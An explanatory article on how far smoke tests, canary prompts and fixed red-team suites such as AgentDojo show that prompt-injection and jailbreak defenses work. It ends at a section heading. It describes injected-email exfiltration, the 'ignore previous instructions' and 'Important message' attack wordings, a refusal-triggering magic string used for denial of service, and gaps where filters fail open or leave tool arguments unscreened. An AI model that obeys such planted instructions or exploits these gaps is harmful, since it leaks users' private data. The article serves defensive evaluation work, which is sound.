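# Do canned test attacks show that AI defenses work?

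## What are canned test attacks, and what are they asked to prove?

A canned test attack is an attack input that someone writes in advance and replays unchanged, whatever the defense. Organizations that run AI systems keep stocks of these inputs to check the safeguards around a model, much as a building manager sprays test smoke at a detector. The tests are cheap and quick, and they give a clear pass or fail, but it is harder to say what a pass shows about the defense.

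A company might give its staff an email assistant that runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, which takes in text and produces text. The assistant can read the user's inbox, including messages from strangers, and can send mail through a tool, which is a function the model calls by producing the right text. A filter, which is a separate classifier, screens incoming messages before they reach the model and blocks the ones it flags as attacks.

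Real systems look much like this. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public hacking contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated assistant of nearly the same design. The organizers chose email because researchers had shown that prompt injection can reach real applications through it. Microsoft has since issued a public vulnerability notice for one such attack.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

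In a jailbreak, the user works against the assistant's developer. For example, an employee might coax the assistant into writing a threatening letter, which the developer forbids.

Prompt injection means planting instructions in the text a model reads to divert it from its user's or operator's task. An employee can do this directly by typing a command telling a company's email assistant to ignore the rules on whose mail it may open. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in outside content that the assistant reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool result. For example, a stranger might send what looks like a routine business message, with a line in it asking for the latest budget figures to be sent to an outside address. The employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the assistant sends off the figures. The employee has typed nothing unusual and may never open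 the stranger's message.

Sources define "prompt injection" differently. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, treats direct prompt injection and jailbreaks as the same thing in its guidance for companies, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt injection" only for attacks by an outsider against the user. The stranger's email would be prompt injection under either definition, and it matters most for the assistant because anyone who knows the address can try it.

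The attack works because an LLM takes in everything as one sequence of text. According to the security researcher Ariel Fogel, no reliable mechanism yet enforces a boundary between the operator's instructions, the user's request and the content an agent retrieves (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Fogel also cited the "lethal trifecta", the developer Simon Willison's name for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The email assistant has all three. Prompt injection still ranks first among the risks to LLM applications in the 2026 list from OWASP, a software security project, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

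### The families of defense

The company's filter is one way to protect the assistant. The simplest way is to change the wording of the prompt. The operator adds a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, telling the model never to obey commands found inside an email. Microsoft (2025) has a more elaborate version called Spotlighting, which also marks the untrusted text. It puts random delimiters around the email, inserts a special character between all its words, or encodes the email in a form that the model can decode but will not treat as the user's own words. Another variant, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the email so that the model still follows it.

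A second approach is to fine-tune the model on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will learn to ignore attacks that weren't in its training examples. Meta SecAlign, for example, is a model trained specifically against prompt injection.

Filters screen what goes into or comes out of a model without changing the model. Most of the filters that Nasr and colleagues examined are small language models fine-tuned on ordinary prompts and known attacks. These filters score each message and block it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. For their contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues tuned each classifier to flag fewer than 5% of the harmless messages in their calibration data.

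Hidden-signal checks rely on something the attacker presumably does not know. A defense called Data Sentinel gives a checking model a secret word and the incoming email, with an order to repeat the word and ignore the email. The email counts as safe if the model repeats the word; otherwise, something in the email has probably taken control of the model. MELON, another such defense, runs the assistant twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a neutral one, to summarize the material that the tools returned in the first run. A tool call that appears in both runs cannot depend much on the user's request, so MELON attributes it to an injection.

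System-level defenses instead limit what the agent may do, regardless of what it reads. Microsoft's Copilot assistant can draft a message in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it. Red Hat, the software company, describes a more ambitious design called CaMeL. One model plans the work from the trusted request alone, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. A custom interpreter then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks tool calls that break the policy for data from that source.

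Microsoft sorts defenses into probabilistic ones, such as prompt wording and filters, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, such as access permissions, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. If the rule is that no email is sent without a click from the user, a tester can examine the code that enforces it and learn a lot from a few well-chosen inputs. A filter has no such rule to examine, and each test email is just one of an enormous number that an attacker could write.

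### Three kinds of canned test

A **smoke test** is a quick check, usually with one or a few inputs, that a defense is running and connected. Developers set it to run whenever they change the code or settings. For the email assistant, a script might send one crude, well-known injection email to a test inbox, and the test passes if the filter blocks it. A careful developer adds an ordinary email that must get through, since a filter that blocks everything would otherwise pass. Red Hat uses the term "policy unit tests" for tests of this form, in which each fixed prompt has an expected "allow" or "deny". *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes unit tests of the guardrail functions that can run on every code change.

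If the script checks only that the assistant sent no mail, the test could pass even with the filter turned off, because the model may have ignored the planted instructions on its own. IMDA warns that correct outputs can mask faults inside an application, so it suggests testing components separately.

A **canary prompt** is a known input that the operations team sends to the live system at intervals to check that the defense still responds as expected. The team could reuse the crude email from the smoke test, sending it every fifteen minutes, say, to the assistant that the staff use. The test passes if the filter blocks the email again, and a failure sets off an alert. Live systems need this because they can change even when nobody at the company has touched the code. For example, a supplier may replace the model behind the service, or the filter may start timing out under load. Website operators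 have long done something similar. AWS's *Synthetic monitoring (canaries)* describes canaries as scripts that run on a schedule and follow the same routes as a customer, so that the operator finds a fault before customers do.

A **fixed red-team suite** is a stored collection of attack inputs that testers run as a batch and summarize as a score. (Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses.) A company's security team or an outside firm typically runs the suite before launch and again after a large change. Testers commonly build one by pairing attack techniques, such as role-play or disguised spelling, with attack goals, such as leaking a customer's records. In an example from IMDA, Fourtitude, which supplies customer-service chatbots in Southeast Asia, wrote 68 seed questions on sensitive subjects. The testing firm AIDX used LLMs to turn these into 680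 adversarial prompts and applied ten structured attack techniques to them.

To test for indirect injection, testers plant the attack in a document or an email, then make an innocent request that causes the assistant to read it. The assistant passes the suite if its score meets a threshold the company chose beforehand. IMDA says that no universal threshold exists, so a score that passes at one company may fail at another.

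### Other things called canaries

Security engineers use the word "canary" for two other things, and both turn up around AI systems.

A canary token is a secret string that a defender plants to detect leaks. The AI version is a random word in the system prompt. If the word appears in the model's output, the prompt has leaked. The open-source tools Rebuff and Vigil both offer this check, but it can miss leaks. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) reports that models could be made to reveal their system instructions without the canary word that preceded them, so the check raised no alarm. Canary tokens are used to detect other people's attacks, unlike canary prompts, which are practice attacks that the defender sends.

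In a canary release, an operator gives a new version of software to a few users first and watches for problems before releasing it more widely. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines the practice as a "partial and time-limited deployment of a change", followed by an evaluation. A canary release need not involve an attack. A company could send canary prompts to a canary release of an assistant whose system prompt contains a canary token, and it would learn something different from each of the three.

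### Attack success rate

Testers usually report the result of a suite as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved:

ASR = successful attack cases ÷ all attack cases

The same assistant and test suite can produce different ASRs, depending on what the tester counts as success and whether the filter is on. Suppose the company's suite holds 200 injection emails. The filter blocks 190 of them, and the model ignores eight of the remaining ten and obeys two. If the attacker's goal is to have mail sent, the ASR is 2 in 200, or 1%. A tester who counts every email that gets past the filter would report 5%. A third tester might switch the filter off, find that the model obeys 60 of the 200, and report 30%.

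In the contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, an attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the attacker's email, the defenses missed it, and the model called the sending tool with exactly the right contents. They also kept a separate count of emails that triggered the tool, whether or not a defense caught them, which helps distinguish a weak model from a weak filter.

Testers also measure clean utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Without it, a filter that blocked every message would look perfect, with an ASR of 0%, even though it made the assistant useless.

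### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack does not change in response to the defense. Every canned test attack is static, however clever. An adaptive attack is one that somebody revises to beat a particular defense, using knowledge of the defense or feedback from it. For example, if the filter blocks the stranger's first email, the stranger can tone down the commands, present the request as office procedure, and send it again.

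*LLMail-Inject* gave contest participants most of what an adaptive attacker would want. The organizers explained how the defenses worked, told participants which stages each submission had passed, and didn't penalize failed attempts. The contest produced 208,095 distinct attack prompts. When Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from this collection on newer models, the attacks were static, although adaptive attackers had written them. An attack is adaptive only while someone is still revising it against the defense being tested. Fixed suites often contain attacks that were once adaptive. Nasr and colleagues point out that the stored prompts researchers reuse did work against earlier models when they were first published.

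### One green result, three claims

People use a pass on a canned test to support three different claims: that the defense is switched on, that it has not got worse, and that it will stop an attacker. Practical guidance often keeps these claims separate, but a dashboard that shows only a single pass result does not. Red Hat's guidance, for instance, recommends unit tests for expected outcomes, regression suites to catch old failures that return, and then adversarial evaluations that imitate real attackers.

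Suppose the light for the email assistant is green because the filter has just blocked the canary prompt. The engineer on call concludes that the filter is running, receives the mail, and can block a message.

The product manager approved an update to the filter on Friday, and takes the same light to mean that the update did no damage. Because this is a claim about change, it requires an earlier result for comparison. It also assumes that the test email represents all the other attacks the filter used to catch, and one email may not represent them well. In another case that IMDA recounts, the testing firm Vulcan examined a manufacturer's internal chatbot for data leaks, and safeguards that passed in English failed in Chinese. If Friday's update had weakened the filter only in Chinese, the filter would still have blocked an English canary prompt.

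Meanwhile, someone in sales is answering a question on a customer's security questionnaire about whether the company protects its assistant against prompt injection. They write "yes, tested every fifteen minutes". The customer will take that as a claim about attackers, including those who haven't written their emails yet and will rewrite any that fail. The evidence is most worrying for this claim. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defenses, with success rates above 90% for most of them, although the originally reported rates were near zero for the majority.

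## What does a passed smoke test or canary prompt prove?

The engineer on call only wants to know whether the filter is running and connected. Antivirus users wanted to know the same about their software in the early 1990s, and researchers made a test for it that is still in use. The antivirus industry has since written a good deal about how little that test can prove, and most of it applies to AI filters too.

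### The EICAR file and GTUBE

The EICAR test file is a 68-character text that most antivirus products treat as if it were a virus. Members of CARO, an informal group of antivirus researchers, created it, and EICAR, the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research, published it. They wanted something a helpdesk worker could read out over the telephone, according to *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), a paper from AMTSO, the industry's testing standards body. The customer types the characters into a text editor and saves the file, and a working scanner should raise the alarm. If it doesn't, no harm is done, because the file is a program for the old DOS operating system that only prints a line identifying itself as a test file.

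EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006) likens using a real virus for testing to setting fire to the office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. EICAR offers its test file to people who want to check that they have deployed their anti-malware software correctly, rehearse their company's response to a virus, or show colleagues what an alert looks like. It also supplies the same file inside a zip archive, and inside a zip archive nested in another, so that users can find out how many layers the software scans.

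AMTSO says that detecting the EICAR file doesn't prove that a scanner is properly configured or that it can detect any real virus. A good scanner may even ignore the file, since vendors don't have to support it. AMTSO prefers the name "installation check file". Scanners catch real malware in many ways, including by watching how a program behaves. But a scanner can recognize the EICAR file just by checking that it starts with the right 68 characters and has nothing after them except a little blank space. That check can work even if the rest of the scanner is broken.

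Spam filters have a similar test called GTUBE, the Generic Test for Unsolicited Bulk Email. It is another 68-byte string, which an administrator mails to an account behind the filter. *The GTUBE*, from the open-source spam filter project Apache SpamAssassin, says that the string can verify that a filter "is installed correctly and is detecting incoming spam", and asks the developers of other filters to add a rule for it.

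The part about detecting spam gives the test too much credit. SpamAssassin adds up points from many rules and marks a message as spam if the total reaches a threshold. In Apache SpamAssassin's published rules, GTUBE alone is worth 1,000 points. If an administrator raised the threshold from 5 points to 50, the filter would let through a lot of real spam but still catch GTUBE.

### Test strings and sample alerts for AI systems

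AI companies have borrowed the idea. In 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a documentation page for developers building on its Claude models, included a long string that deliberately triggered a refusal. Anthropic runs classifiers that can cut off a reply while Claude is still producing it, and developers have to write code to handle the interruption. The string let them test that code without writing a forbidden request. A pass showed that the developer's application handled refusals properly, but not how well the classifiers recognized harmful requests, and Anthropic didn't claim otherwise.

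Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that attackers could also hide the string in a document or support ticket, and a Claude-based application that read it would stop responding. If the application kept the string in its conversation history, every later request would fail too until somebody removed it. Frichette advised developers to strip the string from incoming text, and later added that Anthropic had disabled it as of May 2026. Anthropic has since dropped it from the documentation.

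A worm known as Bat/Bwg.a@MM began with the EICAR string, and when it first appeared, many antivirus scanners reported it as the harmless test file. The test file's definition now allows only blank space after the string, and no more than 128 characters in all, to prevent this. A company running canary prompts could make the same mistake. If it tells the filter not to raise an alert for the canary email, the exception must cover only that exact email, not a longer one that starts the same way.

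Microsoft's security service, Defender for Cloud, has two kinds of test that can look alike on a dashboard. One is a button that creates sample alerts for simulated resources. Microsoft suggests using these to check that alerts reach the right mailboxes and monitoring systems. A sample alert can appear even if no detector has detected anything. The other test is a notebook, a small runnable program that sends simulated attacks, including a jailbreak attempt and a phishing link. Swift (2025), in *Defender for AI services*, calls it "the EICAR test for AI workloads". An alert from the notebook means that the detector worked and the alert got through, at least in the sandbox Swift tells readers to set up for the test.

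### Faults that a smoke test can catch

AI safeguards can fail without anyone noticing, and vendors' own documentation describes several ways this can happen. The simplest is that the filter is switched off. Microsoft lets approved customers of its content filter for AI models turn off filtering entirely or choose an "annotate only" mode, in which the classifiers still label harmful text but block nothing. A smoke test that checks for the label would pass in this mode, so the test needs to check that the message was blocked.

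A filter can also fail open, meaning that traffic goes through unchecked when the filter breaks. Microsoft says that if its content filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The response carries the usual success code, with an error message inside it saying that the contents weren't filtered, so a developer who never checks for that message won't find out.

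A canary prompt will catch this fault if the filter is down all afternoon. An intermittent fault is harder to catch. If the filter times out on 2% of requests, a single test has a 98% chance of passing, or higher if the test email is short and timeouts mostly affect long ones. Counting the error messages in live traffic would work better than sending more tests.

Swift also lists "silent loosening" of filters as a risk. Microsoft's filter grades text as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and the customer chooses where blocking starts. If someone moves that point from medium to high, the filter still blocks a high-severity test input, so the test keeps passing. A medium-severity input would now get through and reveal the change. Testers have a good reason to prefer crude, high-severity inputs, since borderline ones cause false alarms. But a team that relies only on crude inputs can't expect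 to notice a loosened threshold, so it should also check the setting.

Some traffic doesn't go through the filter. Microsoft doesn't apply its content filter to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text, and no written test prompt would reveal that. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that AI labs have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. Sending canary prompts to a lab's public service would reveal nothing about the safeguards on internal use.

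The gap to worry about in the email assistant is in its tools. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* explains that its standard guardrails check a model's prompt and response. Nothing checks the parameters that the agent passes to a tool, or validates outside data when a tool brings it in. AWS recommends that developers add their own checks before and after each tool call.

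Other products have different gaps. By default, the guardrails in agentgateway, a program that sits between applications and models, screen the results of tool calls but not their arguments. In the email assistant, the stolen budget figures would be in the arguments. Microsoft's filter can detect indirect attacks only if the developer has put delimiters around documents, such as emails, in the prompt.

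So the test has to take the same route as the attack. If the engineer types the planted instruction into the chat box, a filter that never screens the inbox may well block it. The engineer should instead email the instruction from an outside address and then ask the assistant to summarize the mail.

### Why the test must isolate the filter

Even on the right route, a pass may be the model's doing and not the filter's. A simple calculation shows how much this matters.

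Suppose the filter has a 1% chance of being off on any given morning. When it is on, it blocks the test email 99.9% of the time. When the email reaches the model, the model refuses to follow the planted instruction 90% of the time. The script counts the test as passed if the assistant sends no mail.

Now take 100,000 such mornings. The filter is off on 1,000 of them, and the test passes on 900 of those because the model refuses. The filter is on for the other 99,000, and the test passes on about 98,990 of those, nearly always because the filter blocked the email. The test therefore passes on 99,890 mornings in all, and the filter is off on 900 of them:

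P(filter off | test passed) = 900 ÷ 99,890 ≈ 0.9%

The passed test lowers the engineer's estimate of the chance that the filter is off from 1% to only 0.9%, because the test passes so often even when the filter is off. A filter that blocked the email every time would still leave the estimate at 0.9%. Each pass multiplies the odds that the filter is off by only about 0.9, so it would take 44 passes in a row to cut those odds a hundredfold. Even that assumes the model's refusals are independent, which is unlikely when it sees the same email every time.

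The engineer would learn much more from a failure than from a pass. The test fails on 100 of the mornings when the filter is off and about 10 when it is on, so after a failure there is about a 91% chance that the filter is off. But with the filter off, the team would need ten tests on average to see a failure.

Suppose the team now replaces the attack with a harmless marker, a made-up code word that the filter is set to block and the model would not normally refuse. The test passes only if the marker never reaches the model. With the filter off, the marker should always get through, but assume an accident, such as a mail server fault, stops it one time in 1,000. The test then passes on one of the 1,000 mornings when the filter is off and on about 98,900 of the mornings when it is on. After a pass, the chance that the filter is off is about 0.001%.

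A smoke test has to isolate the component it checks. Antivirus testers do this with a file called CloudCar. Many scanners check both local records and an online service, and a tester may need to know whether the connection to that service works. Each vendor can provide a harmless file that only its online service detects. AMTSO's description requires that the scanner catch the file when the network is connected and miss it when the network is disconnected. Without the disconnected run, the tester can't be sure that the online service did the detecting. The email assistant's team can run an equivalent test by turning off the filter in a test copy of the system, sending the canary email, and checking that the light goes red.

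Some services also report which component acted. When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops a reply, the response carries a special stop code, while the model's own refusals come back as ordinary text. Anthropic warns that classifier refusals count as successful responses, so a team that monitors only error rates will miss them. Microsoft's filter returns its own error code when it blocks a prompt. A script that checks for such a code can use a realistic attack, because a refusal by the model won't count as a pass.

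### What a special test string leaves out

Somebody has to write a rule for the harmless marker, so a pass may show only that this rule works. *LLM guardrails*, a guide by Sobolik and George from the monitoring company Datadog, describes input guardrails that combine fixed patterns for well-known attack phrases with a machine-learning classifier for subtler attacks. If the canary email contains one of those phrases, a fixed pattern may catch it even if the classifier crashed weeks ago. To test the classifier, the team would need a separate input that no fixed pattern matches.

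Vendors may also design their products to recognize a well-known test. Spycar was a set of harmless programs that imitated the behavior of spyware to test whether security products would react to it. Its makers compared the EICAR file to the test button on a smoke detector, and Spycar to a simulated fire. But vendors wrote signatures for the Spycar programs, so a product could pass by recognizing the programs rather than their behavior. AMTSO says that Spycar has long been of little use for evaluating products. A company could create the same problem by accident if it logs its canary prompts along with real attacks and later trains its filter on the log.

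Even if a defense gives the test email no special treatment, blocking it is evidence only about that email and others very like it. Similarly, a scanner that catches the EICAR file may still miss a virus hidden in a document's macros. In a conference paper on getting more out of the EICAR file, Abrams (1999) warned users not to think they were learning something they were not. Abrams knew of one scanner that would flag the file from its first 30 characters alone. Using more inputs, and more varied ones, would help, but that turns the smoke test into a small fixed suite, which has its own statistical problems.

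### Threat Image Projection

Airports run a more ambitious canary test that measures how well screeners detect threats. In Threat Image Projection (TIP), software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, a bomb or another threat into the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener has to spot it during normal work. As *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains, a screener who spots it learns immediately that the threat was fictional. According to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report from the US government's audit office, managers at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) review the scores every month, and screeners who fall below a target that the TSA keeps secret must take remedial training.

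TIP has advantages over a test string. The threats vary and appear among ordinary bags, and the result is a hit rate, the share of inserted threats that screeners catch. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport.

That figure covers only threats from the software's library, and the pictures aren't always convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate a sample of 600 images. They estimate that 34% of TIP images contain a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in trays and 8% for images of bags. The researchers worry that screeners might look for the flaws instead of the weapons, which could raise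 the hit rate while making security worse.

The TSA has other ways to find out whether someone could get a weapon through a checkpoint. GAO describes covert "red team" tests, which the agency bases on current threat intelligence and uses to examine procedures and equipment as well as screeners. The Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General also ran covert tests in September 2015. At a House hearing, a member read out the findings, which included human error, failures of technology and procedure, and "layers of security simply missing". A TIP score couldn't have revealed a missing layer, because it covers only what happens at the X-ray screen.

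GAO found that in every year it examined, some airports' TIP results were missing from the TSA's national database because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploads. Canary prompt results can go missing too. If the script that sends the test email crashes on a Friday evening, no test runs, so no failure is recorded, and the dashboard may show Friday's green light all weekend. The team can prevent this by having the dashboard treat a missing result as a failure.

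## What does a low score on a fixed attack suite prove?

The email assistant followed the injected instructions in two of the 200 emails in the company's suite, an attack success rate (ASR) of 1%. How much this should reassure the company depends on what those 200 emails contained.

### How AgentDojo works

Developers of prompt injection defenses often report scores on AgentDojo, so it is a good suite to examine. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated environments: a Slack chat, a travel agency, an online bank, and an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage. Each has made-up records and tools that read or change them.

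A **user task** is an ordinary request, such as asking who else is coming to a networking event. An **injection task** is an attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to email a security code from the user's inbox to an outside address. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, and each pair is one security case.

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
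|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

AgentDojo's records contain placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write something, such as the description of a calendar event. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls needed to complete it, and the software puts the injection in a placeholder that those calls will retrieve. Otherwise the agent might never read the attack, and the test would count that as a success for the defense. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) notes that AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, to check whether the agent can do it at all.

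The software then inserts the goal into a stock template. The standard one, called "Important message", is written to look like a note from the user to the model. It addresses the model by name and asks it to do the attacker's task before returning to the original one. Only the names and the goal change from case to case.

When the agent finishes, one short program checks whether it completed the user's task, and another checks whether it carried out the attacker's, for example by looking for an email to the attacker's address. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use an LLM as the grader because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the grader too.

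The results include three scores. ASR is measured over the security cases, and clean utility is measured over the user tasks. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without side effects from the attack.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no added defense, had an attack success rate of 48%, a clean utility of 69% and a utility under attack of 50%. The 629 cases cost about $35 to run.

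These scores depend on the test software as well as the model. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* reimplements the benchmark with a later version of the tasks and its own code for running the agent. Using the same stock attack, it got an ASR of 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to the 7.3% on the original leaderboard, but 31% for GPT-4o. A company with a limit of 40% would have rejected GPT-4o based on the original score and accepted it based on the reimplementation's.

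Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that other researchers could add attacks, including adaptive ones, and wrote that a static benchmark would be of limited use. But according to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), developers have tested most defenses only against the handwritten attack wordings that come with such benchmarks.

### Jailbreak suites and scanners

Some jailbreak suites store attacks, while others store only the attackers' goals. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) stores 510 goals, which are harmful behaviors such as writing a program that secretly records keystrokes, and uses 18 attack methods to turn them into prompts. Some of these methods optimize a prompt against the tested model, while others paste the request into an existing jailbreak. For most behaviors, a fine-tuned language model then decides whether the tested model complied. A genuine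 attempt counts as compliance even if the resulting program doesn't work, because the suite tests the model's safeguards, not its skill.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides 100 harmful behaviors and the exact prompts that several attack methods produced for them, so that anyone can replay the prompts on another model or defense. An LLM grades the replies. The suite also has 100 harmless requests on the same topics, to catch models that refuse too much. Chao and colleagues point out that replaying prompts developed against an undefended model gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve against a defended one.

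Scanners package these steps into software that a company can run against its own system. Nvidia's garak has probes, which send attack prompts, and detectors, which look for signs of success in the replies. Most of its probes replay stored prompts, though a few use a second model to write new ones. Microsoft's PyRIT can also replay stored prompts, and its converters can disguise them by translating or encoding them. It can also have an attacking model converse with the target and revise its approach, while separate scorers grade the results. Promptfoo has an LLM write attacks to suit a description of the application, and usually has an LLM grade the replies too. It saves the attacks to a file, and a team that reruns that file every week is using a fixed suite, even though a model wrote the attacks.

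### What a score of zero can establish

Suppose that the assistant had resisted every email in the suite. Its true ASR might still be above zero, because a small suite can miss a rare failure. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the *n* trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

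p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no successes in 100 trials, the bound is about 3%. With no successes in AgentDojo's 629 cases, it is about 0.5%, and with none in the current version's 949 cases, it is about 0.3%. The company's result, two successes in 200, is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.1%.

Published zeros often come without such a bound. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) gives AgentDojo results for three versions of a small Llama model. Two results have confidence intervals, but the best one, 0.00%, is reported without one. The percentages fit a run of 330 cases, which would put the upper bound for the best version at 0.9%. The second-best version scored 0.91%, so the evidence that the best one is safer is weaker than the zero suggests.

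*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports an AgentDojo score of 0.00 ± 0.00 for its defense. Scoring zero on every run of the same cases produces a spread of zero, but this shows only that the result is repeatable, because repeated runs add no new attacks to the sample.

Even a properly calculated bound applies only to attacks from the same source as the test cases, because the formula treats those cases as random draws from a larger population. For AgentDojo, that population is at best the tasks and goals that its makers might have written, all delivered in the stock wording. A real attacker's emails aren't drawn from that population, so the bound doesn't limit how often they succeed.

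The score also depends on the mix of tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a tool filter, which has the model choose the tools it will need before it reads any outside content. This cut GPT-4o's ASR to 7.5%, largely because many of AgentDojo's user tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs to send or change something. In 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. An assistant used mostly to answer email would face that situation far more often, since it would need the sending tool for nearly every request.

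### One wording, hundreds of cases

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and AgentDojo's aren't. Its 629 cases contain only 27 attacker goals, each repeated across 16 to 40 user tasks. If a model refuses to forward a security code while checking the calendar, it will probably refuse while summarizing a document too. One of the travel goals failed against GPT-4o in every case.

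Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent cases the sample is worth:

effective cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here *m* is the number of cases in each group and *r* is the correlation between cases in the same group. AgentDojo has about 23 cases per goal. If the correlation were 0.5, the 629 cases would be worth about 52 independent ones, and a score of zero would have an upper bound of 5.6% instead of 0.5%. If cases with the same goal always had the same result, the 629 cases would be worth 27 independent ones and the bound would be 10.5%.

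Some recent papers account for related test cases. *GRAD* (2026) reports 70 attack runs but notes that they come from only 35 user tasks and that runs sharing a task aren't independent. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) calculates its intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related cases instead of individual cases.

These corrections still don't account for the wording, which all 629 cases share. The suite contains only one of the possible wordings, so putting *n* = 1 into the formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the share of wordings that would get past the defense.

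An attack's wording strongly affects how often it succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues tried three other wordings on GPT-4o, including the well-known command to ignore previous instructions, and each succeeded in only 4% to 6% of cases. If AgentDojo had shipped with one of those, an undefended GPT-4o would have looked fairly secure. Addressing GPT-4o as Claude in the note cut the success rate from 46% to 24%, so a company that replays stored attacks written for another model may get a better score just because they use the wrong name.

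Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a defense in place, PromptArmor, which uses an LLM to find and remove injected instructions. On AgentDojo's Slack cases, a stock attack got past it 8% of the time. The researchers then tried seven other fixed templates on the cases where the first attack had failed. These templates present the injection as trustworthy background information, sometimes next to an obviously malicious decoy. They raised the total attack success rate to 72%, before any attack had adapted to PromptArmor's responses.

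### Averages and attackers

A suite's score is an average over its cases, but an attacker can choose which case to use. Attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo succeeded 48% of the time on average. In the Slack environment, where outsiders control much of what the agent reads, they succeeded 92% of the time, so an attacker who knew this would target Slack users.

The same thing can happen in the company's suite. Suppose its 200 emails use 20 techniques, with ten emails each, and both successful attacks were fake invoices. The average success rate is 1%, but the rate for fake invoices is 20%. An attacker who discovers this will send only fake invoices, and can send many of them. The security team would learn more from results broken down by technique than from the overall score, although ten emails are too few to measure any one technique well.

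Some researchers count a case as a success for the attacker if any of several attacks works on it. When Debenedetti and colleagues took the best of their four wordings for each case, the attack success rate (ASR) rose by about ten points. *Render Before Reading* (2026) applies the same rule to seven templates and 130 pairs of tasks and goals. This score can be much higher than the average ASR across templates. If each template worked on a different seventh of the pairs, the average would be 14%, but the score under this rule would be 100%. That score is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve, though it only covers the templates somebody thought to write.

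An average also gives every goal the same weight. AgentDojo's goals include emailing someone a friendly greeting and sending the attacker as much of the user's money as possible. A defense that stopped all the greetings and none of the transfers could still have a low attack success rate.

### When the model resists on its own

A low score may be due to the model rather than the defense. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's stock attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense. *GRAD* reports that an undefended DeepSeek model read all 70 injections and followed one. Any filter added to these models would score near zero, even if it did nothing.

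JailbreakBench shows how misleading a low score can be. In its tests, a popular handwritten jailbreak succeeded on 90% of the harmful behaviors with Vicuna, an open model, and on none with GPT-4. Chao and colleagues then added a filter that blocks text with improbable sequences of words, and neither rate changed. A tester who had tried only GPT-4 could have reported that the filter stopped every attack.

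A model can also get a low score because it is too weak to carry out the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that Command R+, one of the weaker models they tested, achieved the attacker's goal in only about 1% of cases, but it completed only 25% of its ordinary tasks. They note that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection gets them to attempt it. A company relying on such a model could lose this accidental protection when it upgraded to a better one.

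Vague attacks can have the same effect. *Render Before Reading* reports AgentDojo trials with an attack success rate of zero, in which the agent had often put off financial actions because the instructions lacked details. An attacker could supply those details.

The remedy is to run the suite with and without the defense and report both scores. If the attack success rate falls from 48% to 7.5%, the defense had some effect, at least against that attack. If it falls from 0.3% to zero, the attacks almost always failed without the defense, so the drop is little evidence of whether the defense works.

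### When the defense blocks useful work

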